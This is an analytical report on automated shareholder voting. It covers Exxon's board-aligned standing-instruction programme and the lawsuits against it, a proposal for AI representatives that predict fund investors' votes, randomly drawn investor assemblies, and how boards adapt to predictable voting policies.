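At one-third enrolment, the pay plan passes, as it would have without the programme. But in the research that Malenko and Shen cite, most companies with at least 30% dissent later changed their pay policies. The programme lowers dissent at the carmaker to that level without changing the plan or persuading any critics. It could also reverse a close result. A plan that 55% of the original voters opposed would pass with 50.5% of the vote.

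Goldman's employees and former partners could have a similar effect on their own. They hold 7.6% of the shares. If none of them had voted in 2025, enrolling all of them would have reduced opposition to the bonuses from 33% to about 30%. The true effect would be smaller, since some of them presumably did vote.

The choice of scope matters most in a merger that needs a majority of all outstanding shares. Without the programme, 79.5% of the carmaker's 62.9 votes would have to be in favour. If the programme automatically votes 7 enrolled shares for the merger, 68.4% of the other votes are enough. Lambert makes the same connection at Tesla. When the letter came out, the company had not yet scheduled its 2026 annual meeting, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, kept hinting at a merger with SpaceX. If the board recommended such a deal, Tesla shareholders who chose the wider scope would back it by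 default, while the programme would not vote the shares of those who chose the narrower scope.

### The estimate of 1,439 flips

Hu and colleagues write in their introduction that "an Exxon-style management-mirror on retail shares" would have flipped 1,439 results. Their recount for index funds that follow management has exactly the same number, so the figure seems to describe index funds' shares rather than individuals' and is at best a stand-in for a programme like Exxon's.

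Even as a stand-in, it makes the generous assumption that a block averaging 22% of each company's shares sides with the board on every item, at every company, for twenty years. It also assumes that nobody overrides the instruction or picks the narrower scope, and that other shareholders vote as they did before. In the carmaker example, moving 22 of the 62.9 votes to the board's side would pass a pay plan that 76% of voters had opposed, assuming those 22 had split like the rest. Seven enrolled shares would not be enough to pass a plan that more than 55.6% had opposed.

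So the estimate is probably far too high for the enrolment that companies can expect at first, but it is less extreme for full enrolment at a company with many individual owners. At Exxon, individual owners hold almost 40% of the shares and voted only a quarter of those at the annual meeting before the programme, according to BCLP's *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders* (2025). Nearly 30% of the company's shares were therefore held by individuals and not voted.

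### The case for raising turnout

Companies say that low turnout among individual shareholders already distorts voting results. Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) argues that when few individuals vote, institutions and activists gain influence. An individual who sensibly ignores the ballot every year might still be willing to spend two minutes setting up a standing instruction.

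Reaching these shareholders one meeting at a time is also expensive. Tesla spent more than $2 million seeking votes from individual shareholders for its last two meetings, according to *SEC批准特斯拉自动投票计划 活动人士担忧* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news summary of Tesla's letter to the SEC.

Exxon adds that shareholders who don't vote would probably agree with the board, since 90% of its retail investors supported the board's recommendations over the previous five years. That figure covers only the minority who voted. It is close to the 91.8% support that the average US director receives from all shareholders, so it doesn't show that individuals are unusually loyal.

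The carmaker example can separate the effect of higher turnout from the effect of the single option. If the 7 new votes had split 90 to 10, opposition would have fallen from 33.3% to 31.0%. The programme lowers it to 30.0%, and the extra percentage point comes from counting the dissenting tenth as supporters. The 90% figure is an average over many items, most of them uncontroversial. If the silent shareholders disliked this pay plan as much as those who voted, higher turnout would have left opposition at 33.3%, and the whole fall would come from the single option.

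In 2026, Vanguard investors could choose among five voting policies, and the board-aligned policy was the most popular, with 38% of participating assets. This supports the companies' claim that many investors want the option, although investors holding the other 62% chose something else.

### What investors object to

Hunter reports that James McRitchie, an investor who has long campaigned through shareholder proposals, called the design that the staff approved "blatantly one-sided". He would prefer standing instructions built around investors' own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. The programme is voluntary, but it makes supporting the board much easier than opposing it, because investors can support the board with one standing instruction but must vote at every meeting to oppose it.

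Debevoise's *From Persuasion to Enrollment* (2025) tells activists who want to replace directors to expect higher costs, because they will have to persuade shareholders to override votes that already favour the board. If the carmaker files its proxy statement on Monday and a critic publishes a serious complaint about the pay plan on Thursday, the nurse's votes are already in. To change them, she has to read the complaint, find the voting form and vote again. Standing instructions with the narrower scope don't apply to contested director elections, but they do apply to a vote on a pay plan, even when there is a campaign against it.

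Critics also complain that the programme dilutes everyone else's votes. In the example, the weight of each original vote falls by 10%, from 1 in 62.9 to 1 in 69.9. But any rise in turnout has that effect, even if every new voter reads the proxy statement. The complaint is justified only if the company obtained the new votes improperly, which the lawsuits against Exxon allege.

### The lawsuits against Exxon

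Two Florida pension funds have sued. The first, the City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System, filed its *Class Action Complaint* (2025) in federal court in New Jersey on 14 October 2025, a month after the SEC staff's letter. The fund accuses Exxon's directors of breaching their fiduciary duties by adopting a programme that violates federal law and impairs shareholders' voting rights. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025) quotes the accusation that the board wants to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy" without making the disclosures that federal law requires.

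The second fund, the Boca Raton Police and Firefighters' Retirement System, sued in the same court on 1 December. Its *Verified Complaint* (2025) relies on federal securities law and New Jersey's proxy statute, which applied because Exxon was a New Jersey company. The fund's lawyers, BFA (2026), describe the instructions as perpetual proxies and say Exxon created the programme in response to the contest in which shareholders elected three dissident directors. Exxon says the reason was low turnout. Both explanations could be true, since a board that has lost seats has good reason to care about uncast votes.

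Lawyers who advise companies are less impressed. Cooley's *Florida City Pension Fund Sues ExxonMobil Over Retail Voting Program* notes that the first fund has a history of filing lawsuits, and calls parts of the wider campaign against these programmes misleading. Some of the rhetoric does go too far. "Perpetual" is a fair word for an instruction with no end date, but participants can cancel it at any time. The argument about disclosure is more serious, because the one-meeting rule limits how far ahead people can hand over their votes, and the staff's letter leaves that rule in place.

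Exxon asked the court to pause the second case until it had ruled on a motion to dismiss the first. The Boca Raton Police and Firefighters' Retirement System (2026) replied in February that this was a delaying tactic, with voting under the programme only weeks away. According to Hunter, such programmes were little used at any company in the 2026 season, so there is little evidence yet of how many shareholders will enrol or how often they will override their standing instructions.

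A New Jersey judge later sent a police pension fund's proposed class action, apparently the Hollywood case, to Texas because it had only a weak connection to New Jersey, according to Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*. The judge left the Texas court to decide whether the programme is legal.

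## AI representatives for individual investors

A company's standing instruction offers shareholders one voting policy, and Vanguard lets fund investors choose among five. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Suyash Fulay, Sercan Demir, Galen Hines-Pierce, Hélène Landemore and Michiel Bakker suggest giving every fund investor their own. A language model would use each investor's stated preferences to estimate how that person would vote on each proposal. The fund would add up the estimates, weighted by how much each person has invested, and vote accordingly.

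The paper proposes the idea but does not test it. The five researchers call for pilots with asset managers, but nobody appears to have run one as of December 2026. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which models predicted other things about people, such as their survey answers.

### How the fund would count

Let *s*ᵢ be the money that investor *i* has in the fund. The investor's weight is that money as a share of everyone's:

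*v*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ ÷ Σ *s*ⱼ

The nurse, with $50,000 in a $50 billion fund, has a weight of one millionth. For each proposal, the model produces *p*ᵢ, the estimated probability that the investor would back it. The fund then calculates:

support = Σ *v*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

The fund can use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a yes or a no. The choice can reverse the result, as in this fund with three investors.

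| Investor | Share of the money | Probability of a yes | Support, unrounded | Support, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 35% | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In the paper, the fund can also split its votes in proportion or cast them all with the majority. If this fund votes with the majority, rounding changes all of its votes from "for" to "against".

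Unrounded probabilities estimate the total better, provided the model's probabilities are right. If the three investors decide independently, there is a 59% chance that those who back the proposal hold most of the money, so rounding gives the less likely result. The error from rounding is greater in a large fund. If a million investors each have a 0.4 chance of voting yes, about 40% of them would, but rounding puts support at zero.

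Rounding has two advantages, though. Investor B can be told which way her representative voted, whereas without rounding it casts 40% of her votes for the proposal and 60% against, whatever she thinks. Without rounding, investors can also gain by exaggerating. An investor who mildly favours a proposal and is rated 0.6 by the model can get all of her votes cast in favour by describing her views in stronger terms. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study what people choose to reveal to an AI proxy.

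### What the model would know about an investor

The fund would ask investors about their background and views when they join, and again before votes on subjects such as climate policy. Some questions would be open-ended so that investors could explain their reasons. For example, an investor might usually support climate proposals but make an exception for the industry she works in. A menu of five policies can't capture that exception. Her representative would notify her of each vote with an explanation, and she could correct it.

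The paper describes two ways to use these answers. With prompting, every investor shares the same model, and the fund gives it one person's answers along with the proposal. The fund can ask the model for a probability or calculate one from the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". With fine-tuning, the fund trains the model further on people's past decisions. This may make it more accurate on similar questions but less reliable on others. For example, a model trained only on environmental votes might do badly on executive pay.

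Both methods require investors to give time to answering questions, which is a problem for a scheme meant to overcome apathy. Choosing a policy from Vanguard's menu takes only minutes, yet only about 2% of eligible investors have done so. The best-known tests of individual prediction used two-hour interviews or surveys that took nearly two and a half hours. Most investors would probably give much less time, and many would give none.

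### How well models predict individuals

The proposal relies on a study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which used long interviews to simulate more than 1,000 people. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the study divided the model's accuracy for each person by how consistently that person repeated their answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, the score is 0.85.

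*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the study's current figures for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The simulation scored 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with survey answers added, compared with 0.74 for a model that had only demographic facts. These are averages, and the simulation did worse on some questions. One version matched 60% of answers, a score of 0.74, on whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on the environment.

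A tougher test produced much worse results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", which are models each given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of those people and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

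| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A model with no information about the person achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random answers. The full set of answers helped the model rank people, but the correlation was weak, at 0.20. Correlations were even lower on political questions, which many shareholder proposals resemble. Neither fine-tuning on the same people's data nor switching to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, improved the results.

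The two studies conflict less than they seem. A model can score well by predicting what most people would say, so a high score is weak evidence that it has captured an individual's views unless the same model does clearly worse without the personal data. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where models with low average error often stayed close to generic expectations. Peng and colleagues also suspect that some test questions in the interview study may have been close to what people had already discussed.

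Organising the answers better has helped a little. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's answers into background, decision procedure and evaluation, and gained about 1.2 percentage points over the raw transcript. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selects the past answers relevant to each new question. With a small OpenAI model, this raised the share of exact matches from 57% to 62% in one wave of the survey and from 56% to 63% in the other.

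The most encouraging evidence for voting comes from Brazil, where *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used fine-tuned models to predict which of two policy proposals a person would prefer. The models beat a rule based only on the person's political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do. Personal data can therefore improve on predictions from party labels, at least when the model learns from choices much like the ones it has to predict.

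None of these studies focused on shareholder proposals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that a digital twin's success at predicting held-out answers doesn't show how far it can replace asking people. A fund would need to know that before it stopped asking its investors.

### The vote an investor would cast if informed

The proposal aims to predict both how an investor would vote today and how she would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study the issue. These aims need separate tests. The second idea comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it "extrapolated volition".

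A fund can check a model's prediction of how an investor would vote by asking her to vote. It can't use that vote to check a prediction of how she would vote if she were well informed, because she votes without the extra information. The closest test is to brief some investors thoroughly and compare their votes with the model's predictions, but those votes would depend partly on who wrote the briefing. Two fair briefings could lead the same person to vote differently, and another vote couldn't settle which was the informed one. The fund could also show an investor the model's reasoning and ask whether she agrees, but a persuasive explanation could change her mind.

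In practice the model's own leanings may fill the gap. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested this on simulated American voters. In one condition the model predicted each voter's choice, as a delegate would. In the other it acted as a trustee, scoring how good a yes and a no would be for the voter in the short and long term. One version of the formula is:

value = *α* × short-term score + (1 − *α*) × long-term score

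Suppose voting yes on the carmaker's climate report scores 40 for the nurse in the short term and 70 in the long term, while voting no scores 55 and 50. No wins 54 to 46 at *α* = 0.8, but yes wins 64 to 51 at *α* = 0.2. The designer chooses *α* and the model produces all four scores, so the nurse's vote can change even if her views stay the same.

The researchers also asked each model for its default position, meaning its answer when it had no voter to represent. The next table shows how often votes on contested policies matched that default when the trustee was weighted towards the long term.

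| Simulated voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, the trustee versions moved towards the experts' view in most cases, which Fulay and colleagues count as a benefit. But every model's default already matched the experts on those questions, so the improvement could be the same drift towards the default. A language model also wrote the voters' biographies, so even the delegate's votes are not based on real ballots.

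The two aims may be hard to separate. In Peng and colleagues' study, the digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, while the real people did not. A model asked how the nurse would vote today may therefore predict the vote of somebody who has read the proxy statement.

### Investor assemblies

Landemore also co-wrote a rival proposal that doesn't need AI. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) propose that a large index fund draw an assembly of 150 of its investors by lot each year. Investors would get lottery tickets in proportion to their investment, but each assembly member would have one vote. The members would meet for a weekend in the autumn to choose their topics, spend a month studying material from experts, and meet again to write voting guidelines for the fund. At first the guidelines would be advisory,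 though the fund would have to justify any departure in detail. Investors who prefer to direct their own votes could opt out.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* sets out five criteria for judging such systems. The assessments below take the later evidence into account.

| Criterion | AI representatives | Investor assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Individual preference representation | Can reflect each investor who supplies their views | Only 150 people speak for themselves |
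| Voting preference fidelity | Depends on predictions that are weak so far | Members vote themselves, but the fund interprets the guidelines |
| Preference quality | Informed views are a guess by the model | Members hear experts and discuss |
| Scalability and cost | Could cover every vote, but has no published budget | About $1.1 million a year for one assembly |
| Engagement and education | Explanations may interest some investors | High for members, low for everyone else |

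The assembly's cost is small for a big fund. Vanguard's S&P 500 funds hold $1.2 trillion and bring in about $480 million a year in fees, so $1.1 million is 0.2% of revenue. (Hart and colleagues put the cost at a seven-thousandth of a basis point of assets, but their own figures give about a hundredth.)

AI representatives may not be cheaper than an assembly. If all 22 million investors eligible for Vanguard's programme had one, and each voted only on the 789 or so shareholder proposals submitted in 2026, the fund would need up to 17 billion predictions. At a hundredth of a cent each, these would cost $1.7 million. The fund could save money by running the model for a random sample of investors, which is enough to estimate the total. But most investors would then have no representative, and the system would lose its main advantage over an assembly.

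A sample of 150 represents minorities reasonably well. The chance that a group making up a fraction *x* of the pool has at least one member in an assembly of *n* people is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which is 95% for a group of 2% in an assembly of 150. Hart and colleagues would also require 60% support for a guideline, so a view held by just under half of investors would very rarely win by chance.

The AI proposal criticises assemblies for self-selection and for the risk that powerful interests capture them. Hart and colleagues call self-selection the weakest point of their design. They would first survey all the fund's investors, then choose members whose starting views match the whole group's. Members would pick the agenda only after being selected, so environmentalists, for instance, couldn't volunteer for a session on the environment. To guard against capture, members would stay anonymous and be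 replaced every year.

In 2024 a Dutch pension fund held an assembly of 55 randomly drawn members in Utrecht. Over three days, they approved 49 proposals on responsible investment for the fund's board. Researchers could use the considered votes of real investors in such assemblies to test a model's predictions of informed views.

### Errors that do not cancel out

A fund might tolerate poor predictions of individuals if the total came out right. Random errors mostly cancel across a million investors, but an error in the same direction for everyone does not. Suppose 40% of investors by money favour a proposal and the model's default is 90% in favour. If each prediction is three quarters the investor's real view and one quarter the default, estimated support is:

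0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 90% = 52.5%

The fund's majority has switched sides. The one-quarter weight is invented, but Peng and colleagues did find a pull towards the default. The twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave without any personal data than to those of the people they represented. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

This gives the model's supplier power that no proxy adviser has had. An update that shifts the default could change a fund's votes even though no investor had changed their mind, and several funds using the same model would shift together. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* calls the representatives "incorruptible", which is hard to accept when the wording of a proposal can reverse a model's recommendation. As a remedy, the paper proposes shared public infrastructure that would let outsiders audit AI votes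 and let investors choose among models, but it doesn't explain who would build this infrastructure.

Accuracy also differs between groups. The paper acknowledges this risk but says detailed personal information should reduce it. In Peng and colleagues' study, each twin had 500 answers from the person it modelled, yet the twins were still more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Weighting votes by money would hide the problem, because the total can be nearly right even if the predictions for people who own 10% of the fund are mostly guesswork.

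### Engagement and deliberation

People who hand their votes to software may stop paying attention. The five researchers reply that fund investors hardly take part now, so they have little engagement to lose, and that an unexpected vote with an explanation might interest them. That argument is reasonable for investors who have never seen a ballot. A bigger danger may be that investors trust the software too much. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), in which people helped develop agents that could represent them in energy decisions, warns in its subtitle that "participation may drive overtrust". Similarly, investors who spend an hour teaching a representative may check it less.

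*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from Google DeepMind, reports the closest experiment on how people feel about being represented. In it, 746 Americans divided a budget among AI safety priorities using three methods. Participants rated joining the discussion themselves at 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent that had interviewed them at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy at 6.1. They generally agreed that the agent had represented them accurately, but some complained of having no agency, and one felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

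Of those three methods, the single AI is most like the proposed voting system, which adds up views without any discussion. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open whether models could simulate deliberation. Anthis and colleagues' results suggest that this would be difficult. When simulated people's agents negotiated written policies, they agreed at the earliest possible moment in all 1,000 discussions, but investors don't agree so readily on climate proposals. The researchers had to introduce a fixed budget to produce real disagreement.

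Discussion also created new ways to gain influence. In 5,947 simulated budget debates, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude rather than one of four competing models. Leaving out deliberation therefore has some benefit, because a weighted sum of predictions doesn't depend on speaking order or message length.

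### The nearest things to a trial

Existing products do part of what an AI representative would do. Good Money Guide reports that the investment app Lightyear lets customers vote at US companies even if they own a fraction of a share, but they still have to cast each vote themselves. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes the UOMI Network, a cryptocurrency project in which software agents vote on behalf of token holders by preset rules. *DAO-AI* (2025) tests an AI voter in similar online organisations, but measures how well its votes match the majority's, not any one person's. Two of the five researchers, Demir and Bakker, have since worked on Bakker and colleagues' share-price model, which doesn't involve asking investors what they want.

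Researchers could run a first test without live votes or an asset manager. They could ask a few thousand fund investors to vote on past shareholder proposals, then repeat the exercise some weeks later to measure the investors' consistency. They could then compare the model's predictions with three simpler methods: giving everyone the same prediction, using demographic facts alone, and following whichever policy each person picks from Vanguard's menu. If the menu choices matched investors' votes as well as the model did, a fund would have little reason to interview investors.

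## Whom boards answer to when votes are automated

Policy menus, standing instructions and AI tools change who decides a vote. Whether they also change how a company behaves depends on its board. Boards can read most voting policies months before the meeting and act on them, so automated votes may have much of their influence before anyone casts them.

### How boards respond to voters they can predict

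Starting in 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act required most US public companies to hold say-on-pay votes. Most boards had no earlier result to react to, but ISS and Glass Lewis had already published their standards. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, studied how boards at 2,008 companies prepared for the votes.

The say-on-pay vote was advisory, and *The Economic Consequences of Proxy Advisor Say-on-Pay Voting Policies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), a summary of the research, points out that a board could have waited for the result. Many boards instead changed their pay plans beforehand in ways the proxy advisers favoured, such as tying share awards to performance or dropping promises to cover executives' tax bills after a takeover. These changes were more common where the company could otherwise expect a negative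 recommendation and where ISS could influence many votes.

On 2 March 2011, Disney asked shareholders to disregard a negative recommendation from ISS. On 18 March it removed the feature ISS objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day. In a survey that Larcker and colleagues cite, more than 70% of directors and executives said proxy advisers' policies or guidance had influenced their pay plans.

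Companies must disclose most changes to executive pay in a filing called Form 8-K, so the researchers could measure how share prices moved on the filing date. Risk-adjusted returns were 0.44% lower for pay changes that fitted the advisers' policies than for others. At a company worth $10 billion, that is $44 million. Larcker and colleagues conclude that outsourced voting leads boards to make choices that reduce their companies' value, though they acknowledge other possible interpretations.

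One possible explanation is that the filing itself was bad news. A board that rewrites its pay plan just before a vote may reveal that it expects to do badly, and investors may mark down the shares for that reason. The researchers found no similar gap in earlier periods, so the features probably aren't harmful everywhere. But boards under pressure may have adopted features that didn't suit their companies, or investors may have reacted to the sign of trouble, and the finding is consistent with both. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* also cites evidence in the advisers' favour, including a study in which share prices rose when advisers backed dissident shareholders.

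Boards adapt to asset managers' rules too. Couvert (2022), in *What is the impact of mutual funds’ ESG preferences on portfolio firms?*, collected more than 17,000 voting policies that 29 large US fund families published between 2006 and 2018. A policy scores +1 if it favours a governance feature, such as majority voting for directors, −1 if it opposes the feature, and 0 if the family decides case by case. Couvert then calculates a score for each company:

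company score = Σ (family's share of the company × family's policy score)

If a fund family that owns 5% of the carmaker switches from opposing majority voting to favouring it, the carmaker's score rises by 0.05 × 2, or 0.10. In Couvert's simplest analysis, a one-point increase in the score is associated with a 25-percentage-point increase in the chance that a company has the feature, so this switch is associated with an increase of 2.5 percentage points.

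Funds might buy companies that already have the features they like. To rule this out, Couvert held fund families' stakes at the previous year's level, so that scores changed only when families rewrote their policies. One family's policy covers hundreds or thousands of companies, so a single company is unlikely to have caused the rewrite. The effect remained and was larger. A general change in opinion could still have influenced both funds and companies, since majority voting became popular with many investors in those years. When Couvert allowed for separate trends in each feature, the result was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

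Other shareholders help pass on the pressure. When a company's fund shareholders favoured a feature, other investors were more likely to propose it, and the proposal was more likely to pass. Companies also adopted features that nobody had formally proposed, perhaps after private talks.

On environmental and social matters, Couvert found no sign that companies adopted the funds' preferences. A likely reason is that the funds didn't enforce them. Funds followed their own policies on 80% of votes overall and 96% of those where the policy opposed an environmental or social proposal, but only 45% where it favoured one. Boards therefore seem to respond more to votes than to published principles. The test was also cruder, because it used broad ratings of companies' environmental and social performance instead of checking for a specific feature.

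Boards' actions after a bad result are harder to interpret. Malenko and Shen cite research showing that most companies with at least 30% dissent on pay later changed their policies. But companies that lose pay votes often have other reasons to change. In the sample used in *Failed Say on Pay*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, shareholders of the losing companies had earned 4% in a year when the broad Russell 3000 index rose 26%. Their chief executives had received an average of $14.2 million the year before the vote, and more in the year of the vote. A board in that position might cut pay even if no shareholder had a voting rule. Researchers could better isolate the effect of the rules by comparing companies just above and just below a level of support at which many investors' policies require a response.

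### Accountability and formal compliance

Predictable rules can make a board more accountable at very little cost. JPMorgan meets only a small share of the US companies where it votes, but a published rule applies to all of them. A director who knows that poor attendance will lose votes can attend more meetings. Couvert similarly argues that published policies let even passive funds influence companies at low cost.

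The same predictability lets a board satisfy a rule without improving what the rule is meant to improve. Suppose one of the carmaker's directors has attended five of eight board meetings, or 62.5%, and ISS recommends voting against anyone below 75%. Before the year ends, the board holds four ten-minute meetings by video, and the director joins them all. Attendance rises to nine out of twelve, exactly 75%, which is enough to avoid a recommendation against the director under that rule. If the adviser excluded short meetings the following year, the board could schedule longer ones.

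Some firms sell companies advice on meeting voters' rules. Alliance Advisors, which advises companies on shareholder meetings, encourages them to study individual investors' guidelines and adjust their decisions and agenda before a proxy adviser has published anything. A company might respond with real concessions or with better paperwork. Either would win it more votes, so the results wouldn't show which it had done.

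However, many voting policies have exceptions, so funds' votes are not entirely mechanical. State Street's 2010 policy favoured electing the whole board every year, unless the company had a large majority of independent directors, fully independent key committees and no "poison pill" against takeovers. In Couvert's data, funds departed from their general policy more often when it had more exceptions and when they had more money at stake. Index funds did so less often than other funds. Exceptions help funds fit their votes to the company, but they also make those votes harder for the board to predict.

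*Which Firms Require More Governance* (Yi, 2025) uses funds' votes to rank companies by how much governance reform they seem to need. The ranking is closely related to companies' governance features but not to poor performance. Yi concludes that funds make nuanced judgements about each company. But funds that mechanically checked a list of governance features could produce the same pattern.

A board's compliance with voting policies helps shareholders only if the policies are good. Griffin compared the 2024 policies of BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, Fidelity, ISS and Glass Lewis on 22 governance topics. All six took the same approach on six topics, four or five agreed on nine, and they were divided on the other seven. They should agree more often if research clearly showed which positions make companies more valuable and the duty to act in investors' interests forced these firms to adopt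 them. Griffin finds conflicting evidence even on the six agreed topics, which include yearly elections for the whole board and majority voting. A predictable voting rule therefore makes a board answer to whoever wrote the rule, whether or not the company is better run as a result.

### What the 2026 season can show

Shareholder proposals fell by 17% in 2026, from 951 to about 789, while average support rose from 24.3% to 27.9%. JPMorgan began using Proxy IQ for its US votes that season and Vanguard greatly expanded its pass-through programme, but the effect of automation can't be determined from these figures.

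The figures differ between sources. EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026) reports that the Conference Board, a business research group, found average support of 24%, up only one point from 2025. The number of environmental and social proposals that came to a vote fell by 47% in Broadridge's data but by about 32% in ISS STOXX's.

A change in the mix of proposals can also raise average support even if nobody votes differently. In 2025, governance shareholder proposals received around 30% support and environmental and social proposals received 11.6%, according to Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review*. If there were equal numbers of each, the average would be 20.8%. If the number of environmental and social proposals then fell by 47% and nothing else changed, the average would rise to 23.6%. That 2.8-point increase is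 most of the 3.6-point rise Broadridge reported. The equal starting numbers are hypothetical, but the real mix moved in the same direction.

The SEC stopped giving substantive answers when companies asked whether they could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. According to ISS STOXX, this encouraged companies and shareholders to settle more proposals privately. It also mentions the political climate and better disclosure by companies.

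Randall reports that support for executive pay plans reached a ten-year high. Boards may have become better at fitting their plans to voters' rules, or voters may have become easier to please. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would need to know which asset managers changed their voting methods and when. They could then compare companies where those managers own a lot of stock with companies where they own little, examining both the votes and what boards changed before the meeting.

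### Four tests of who decides

Edelman, Thomas and Thompson, in *Shareholder Voting in an Age of Intermediary Capitalism*, argue that the traditional theory of voting no longer fits the people and institutions that hold shares. The party that the law names as the principal may have little to do with the vote. The *effective principal* is the party whose preferences in fact determine it, and four questions help to identify that party:

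- **Who writes the rule?** This matters most when nobody reviews the individual ballot.
- **Who can override the rule for one vote?** The power is worth little to someone who doesn't know about the vote or has no time to study it.
- **Who can see how the rule worked?** A person who sees only the final vote can't tell a considered decision from a mistake.
- **Who can replace the decision-maker?** Someone who can't change a vote may still influence it by threatening to take the job elsewhere.

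| Arrangement | Writes the rule | Can override one vote | Can see how the rule worked | Can replace the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-voting fund | Proxy adviser | Asset manager | Adviser and manager. Outsiders see the votes but often not the adviser's name | Manager can change adviser |
| Custom policy | Asset manager | Asset manager | Manager and adviser. Outsiders see the votes and general guidelines | Fund's board can change manager |
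| In-house AI tool | Asset manager, with the model interpreting vague terms | Manager's staff, if they review the draft | Manager, if it keeps the drafts | Manager can change the model; fund's board can change manager |
| Pass-through voting | Author of the chosen policy | Some institutions, and sometimes the manager | Policy's author. Investors see published votes and guidelines | Investor, within the manager's menu |
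| Mirror voting by index funds | Lawmakers or the manager choose the formula; other shareholders supply the votes | Nobody, if the formula is strict | Anyone with the vote totals and the funds' records | Nobody can replace the other shareholders |
| Board-aligned standing instruction | Company's board | Shareholder | Shareholder, who can read the board's recommendations | Shareholder can cancel |
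| AI representative (proposed) | Investor and the model's designer | Investor | Investor sees an explanation, which may not be the real reason | Fund, unless it lets investors choose a model |

With a standing instruction, the shareholder can check or override a vote and cancel the arrangement, but the board decides how her shares are voted if she does nothing. Whether she or the board is the effective principal depends on how often shareholders use their powers, and Exxon's programme is too new to show how often they do.

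Pass-through voting also leaves some power with the manager. Under Vanguard's *Proxy Voting Pilot*, investors' choices did not apply at certain meetings, including in infrequent cases where a single vote for all of a fund's shares was judged to be in investors' interests. If this happened in a close merger vote, investors would lose their say when it might have mattered.

Published votes can be misleading. *Mutual funds' strategic voting on environmental and social issues* (Michaely, Ordonez-Calafi and Rubio, 2024) found that some environmental and social funds opposed environmental and social proposals when their votes might decide the result, but supported them when the result was not in doubt. Their average support therefore overstated their influence. These funds belonged to families that put profit first, and in close votes they followed the family's preferences over their own stated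 aims.

### Who the effective principal might be

A change in the nurse's views would not change the vote under a benchmark policy, a custom policy or an in-house AI tool, even though she is the beneficial owner and her money is at stake. She could sell her shares in the fund, but Griffin argues that investors have little reason to choose a fund for its voting, because one person's money hardly affects a result and rival funds also gain from any improvement. Consistent with this argument, Couvert found that investors did not put noticeably more money into funds that changed their voting policies, even when the changes strengthened shareholders' rights. Passing the vote to the nurse would give her real power, but few investors have used this option so far.

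Asset managers have a stronger claim to be the ones boards answer to. They write custom policies, they can override most automatic votes, and companies seem to adopt the governance features the managers favour. In Couvert's data, the managers' votes matched their own policies 80% of the time, compared with 76% for management's recommendations and 68% for those of ISS.

The Big Three have less voting power than their holdings suggest, though. *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power* (2026) finds that on average they vote only 73% of the shares they report, which is consistent with some clients keeping their votes. Suppose a manager reports 20 of a company's 100 shares, and shareholders vote 80 in total. The manager appears to control 25% of the vote, but if it votes only 73% of its shares, it casts 14.6 votes, or about 18%. Griffin also points out that it is odd to give index funds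 this role. People buy them because picking the better companies is so hard, yet their managers are supposed to know which governance rules make companies better.

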